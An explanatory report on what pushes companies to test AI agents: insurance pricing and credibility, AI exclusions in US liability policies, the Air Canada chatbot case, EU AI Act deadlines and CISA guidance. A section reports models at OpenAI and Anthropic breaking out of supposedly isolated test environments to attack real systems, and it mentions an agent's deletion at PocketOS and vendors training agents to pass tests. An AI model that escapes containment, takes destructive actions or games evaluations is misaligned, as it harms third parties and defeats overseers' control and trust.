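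No independent study seems to have tested whether certified agents fail less often than others. A simple comparison wouldn't show whether certification reduces failures, since careful vendors are probably the first to apply. AIUC may eventually provide better evidence from its insurance claims, if it publishes them.

### How insurance could reward testing

Suppose a retailer's AI agent has an 8% chance each year of causing a $50,000 loss. The expected loss is $4,000, and an insurer that adds 40% for its costs and profit would charge $5,600. If testing halves the risk, the premium falls to $2,800, and the retailer saves money as long as the testing costs less than $2,800 a year.

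AIUC wants to create this kind of incentive. According to AgentCertified, the price of its insurance depends on the audit results. According to the podcast, insurance through Lloyd's of London gives the tester "skin in the game", because lax testing leads to claims. That is an advantage over an ordinary audit, but it depends on who pays the claims. If the insurers at Lloyd's pay them rather than the auditor, the auditor still has a reason to please the vendor that pays its fee.

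An insurer can also set conditions, such as a $100 cap on each refund and a $2,000 cap on each day's total, and refuse to pay if the retailer had switched them off. These caps make the risk easier to price than test results do, because the agent can't pay out more than $2,000 in a day however badly it behaves. The insurer should also leave the retailer to bear part of each loss, because a retailer with full cover has less reason to be careful than one with no insurance.

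Pricing the test results is much harder because insurers have so few losses to learn from. Under a traditional actuarial rule, an insurer relies fully on its own record only after 1,082 claims, enough to put the observed frequency within 5% of the true one nine times out of ten. With fewer claims, it gives its own record a weight of:

Z = √(n / 1,082)

Here *n* is the number of claims. An insurer with 500 retailers and an 8% annual claim rate would see about 40 claims in a year, so Z would be about 0.19. It would base the other 81% of its estimate on something else, such as claims for older kinds of software. To reach 1,082 claims, it would need about 13,500 retailers for a year or 500 retailers for 27 years. Over 27 years, the retailers would have replaced the models they started with.

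Insured losses may also happen at the same time, because so many agents run on the same few models. If 1,000 retailers each have an 8% chance of a $50,000 loss in a year and the losses are independent, the insurer will rarely pay more than about $5.5 million in a year. If a single flaw in a shared model causes all the losses, the insurer will pay nothing in most years and $50 million in the rest. The average yearly payout is $4 million in both cases, but the second could bankrupt a small insurer.

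### AI exclusions in US liability policies

Many US insurers have responded to this uncertainty by trying to avoid it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. They apply to commercial general liability insurance, which covers a business when it injures other people or damages their property.

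Form CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" from generative AI. The last category includes libel and some invasions of privacy. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of form CG 40 48, excludes only personal and advertising injury. A third form is for separate policies on products and completed work. The definition of generative AI quoted in *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* covers any system that learns from data and can create content or responses, so it would include a refund agent that writes to customers.

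The forms would make little difference to wrongful refunds, because general liability insurance already doesn't cover a retailer's own lost money. They would matter if the agent told a customer that a damaged kettle was safe and the kettle then caught fire. The law firm Fenwick says that cyber insurance could traditionally cover data breaches involving AI, and that technology companies' professional liability policies could cover faulty software. Those policies often didn't mention AI, but insurers are now adding terms that explicitly cover it or, more commonly, exclude it.

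It isn't clear how many businesses have lost cover. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the insurance lawyer Alana McMullin says a growing number of insurers are asking state regulators for permission to use AI exclusion forms. An insurer with permission may not add the exclusion to every policy. Insurance News expected the 2026 renewals to give the first real indication of how widely insurers would apply the exclusions.

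A retailer whose insurance excludes losses caused by AI has more reason to test its agent, because it would bear those losses itself. But a blanket exclusion applies however well the agent has been tested, so good results gain the retailer nothing from its insurer. Specialist cover is more promising. A policy that pays when an AI system performs worse than expected requires a measured baseline, so somebody has to test the system before the insurer can sell the policy. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and the Canadian company Armilla began selling cover for AI errors through Lloyd's in 2025.

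### When a company must pay for its chatbot's mistake

Insurance gives companies a reason to test only if they would otherwise have to pay for the damage. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, is an early example of a deployer paying for its chatbot's mistake. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounted bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers could claim the discount up to 90 days after buying a ticket, but the airline did not allow claims after travel and refused to pay.

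Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

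Other courts don't have to follow a small-claims tribunal's decision, and the chatbot in this case only gave bad advice. But the reasoning seems to apply at least as strongly to an agent that wrongly refuses a refund, because the refusal is an action taken in the retailer's name. The decision doesn't settle whether a deployer can recover its losses from the company that built the chatbot.

The award was also far too small to pay for a test programme. Suppose 10,000 passengers had received the same wrong answer and each had lost C$650. Their total loss would be C$6.5 million, but if only 1% of them claimed, the airline would pay C$65,000. A company can therefore be liable for the full loss but pay only a small part of it. In this case, the airline could have caught the error with a cheap test, by asking the chatbot about each published policy and comparing its answers with the policy page.

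### The EU AI Act in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act goes further than liability because it can require testing before anyone suffers a loss. It came into force in 2024, but its duties start at different times, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed some of them. The dates below come from that regulation and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

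| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties, and a duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as surgical robots |

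The EU's AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to give certain information to authorities and to companies that build products on the model. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) says that developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of human control. A vendor that builds a refund agent on someone else's model can now report the model's developer to the Commission's AI Office for breaking these rules. The ability to report may help the vendor get better information, but it doesn't oblige anyone to publish test results for the vendor's customers.

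The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to developers with a turnover below €500 million, so a small developer could be fined much more than 3% of its turnover. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that the Commission can fine a developer just for refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation. Detailed rules on access to models and the choice of independent experts took effect on 10 August, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

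Lawyers disagree about how strong these powers are. Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot keep a model off the European market. He may be right in practice, because a developer that refuses mainly risks a fine, and Europeans might still reach the model online. The AI Office also has few people for this work. Before the powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety.

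### What the Act requires of business products

The European Commission's *AI Act* imposes its strictest duties for products only on high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who can get a loan. A refund agent is probably not high-risk, so it mostly has to identify itself as AI. The Act doesn't require the retailer or the vendor to test whether the agent pays fraudsters.

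If the same retailer uses AI to sort job applications, the product's developer will have to manage its risks, document how it works, make it accurate and secure enough for its purpose, and design it so that people can oversee it. The retailer, as deployer, will have to follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and assign competent people to oversee it. Developers will assess their own compliance for most of the listed uses, but certain biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, can require an outside assessor.

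According to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026), a deployer also takes on the developer's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk product, substantially modifies it, or repurposes another product for a high-risk use. A retail manager who adapts a general office agent to rank job applicants could therefore make the company responsible for all the developer's testing and documentation, perhaps without realising it.

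The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus delayed them, largely because the technical standards weren't ready. A company that meets those standards is presumed to comply with the law. European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and the others were still in development. So companies have guidance on how to organise the work but not yet on how accurate or secure a product has to be.

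The delay also gives vendors a reason to launch early. A high-risk product on sale before 2 December 2027 can stay on sale without meeting the new duties unless its design changes significantly. The exemption covers copies sold after that date too. Public authorities lose it in August 2030, but private companies have no such deadline. AI vendors may find it hard to keep the exemption for long, because they will want to adopt better models, and a new model could count as a significant change. If it does, some vendors might keep an old model that they would otherwise have replaced with a safer one.

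### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first major use of its new powers may concern the break-ins during tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office considered them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In October the office sent formal requests about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

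On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could begin that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission also wants to know whether the break-ins affected organisations in the EU. MLex reported in September that a separate incident with OpenAI's models involved a German website.

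The main legal obstacle is that the Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development of models before they go on the market, though this exemption explicitly excludes testing in real-world conditions. The companies meant to run their tests in isolated environments, but the models attacked real systems. The exemption probably applies if the developer's intention decides the matter, but probably doesn't if the model's actions do.

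Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, argues that the law can't have a "regulatory black hole" for an agent that escapes into the real world. The Commission has suggested that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and plans to decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that this was not enough for legal certainty, and that the law would need updating if the exemption turned out to be that broad.

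Even with a broad exemption from the AI Act, a developer that breaks into another company's computers may face other laws, including those on hacking and damages. But those laws mostly apply after the harm is done. The AI Act could require a developer to show that its test environments are properly isolated before it puts a model in them, and a broad exemption would remove that requirement for the models that need it most.

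### Guidance without penalties

On 1 May 2026, a week after the PocketOS deletion, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) released non-binding guidance for organisations that adopt AI agents. It released the document, *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK.

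The agencies advise companies to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. In a passage quoted in AutoKaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch*, they say companies should prioritize resilience, reversibility and containing risk over efficiency. This would have been good advice for PocketOS and Railway, since a 48-hour delay on deletions is the kind of reversibility the agencies recommend.

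The guidance covers ordinary business agents outside the EU's high-risk list, and it took effect without waiting for technical standards. But a company can ignore it without immediate consequences. It might gain some force indirectly if insurers make parts of it a condition of cover, or if customers who sue after an accident use it to argue that a reasonable company would have limited what its agent could do.

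### Do mandates produce safety or paperwork?

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the AI Act overregulates and asks too much of high-risk systems, and that the Digital Omnibus provided more time without fixing this. The EU partly agrees, acknowledging in the Omnibus that compliance has been a heavier burden than expected. The Omnibus also weakened an earlier duty to make sure that staff understand AI. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level.

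Companies may also comply without learning anything about their products. In a post for ISACA, an association for IT auditors, the training company QA warns that badly applied frameworks become "compliance relics", which produce documents without improving anyone's understanding of how a system behaves. QA paid for the post and may gain from demand for assurance skills, but the risk is real, since a written plan for human oversight doesn't stop staff from approving everything they see.

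Slow approval can also cause harm. Suppose a retailer's staff wrongly refuse 3% of valid refund requests and an agent would refuse only 1%. With 10,000 valid requests a day, a 90-day wait for approval would mean 18,000 more wrongful refusals (2% × 10,000 × 90). This is a good argument against slow approval, but the retailer can't know that the agent's rate is 1% unless somebody has tested it.

Companies produce plenty of paperwork without a mandate. Most of the agents in the AI Agent Index had compliance certificates, but few had published safety tests. A better rule could require test results, such as the share of attacks that succeeded, instead of plans. Vendors might then train their agents to pass the required tests, so an outside tester would need to keep some of the attacks secret, as Gray Swan does.

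*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) cites the Commission's estimate that compliance costs €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. A vendor with 1,000 customers could recover that by charging each of them about €40 at most, but a company that builds a recruitment tool for itself has to pay the full amount. The Omnibus gives smaller companies some relief by letting them use a simpler quality management system.

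A legal duty to test makes the most sense when the person at risk isn't the buyer. A retailer can try a refund agent, restrict it or choose another, but a job applicant can't choose the software that sorts applications and may never find out that it wrongly rejected them. Without a claim from the applicant, neither liability nor insurance will make the employer or the vendor pay for the mistake.
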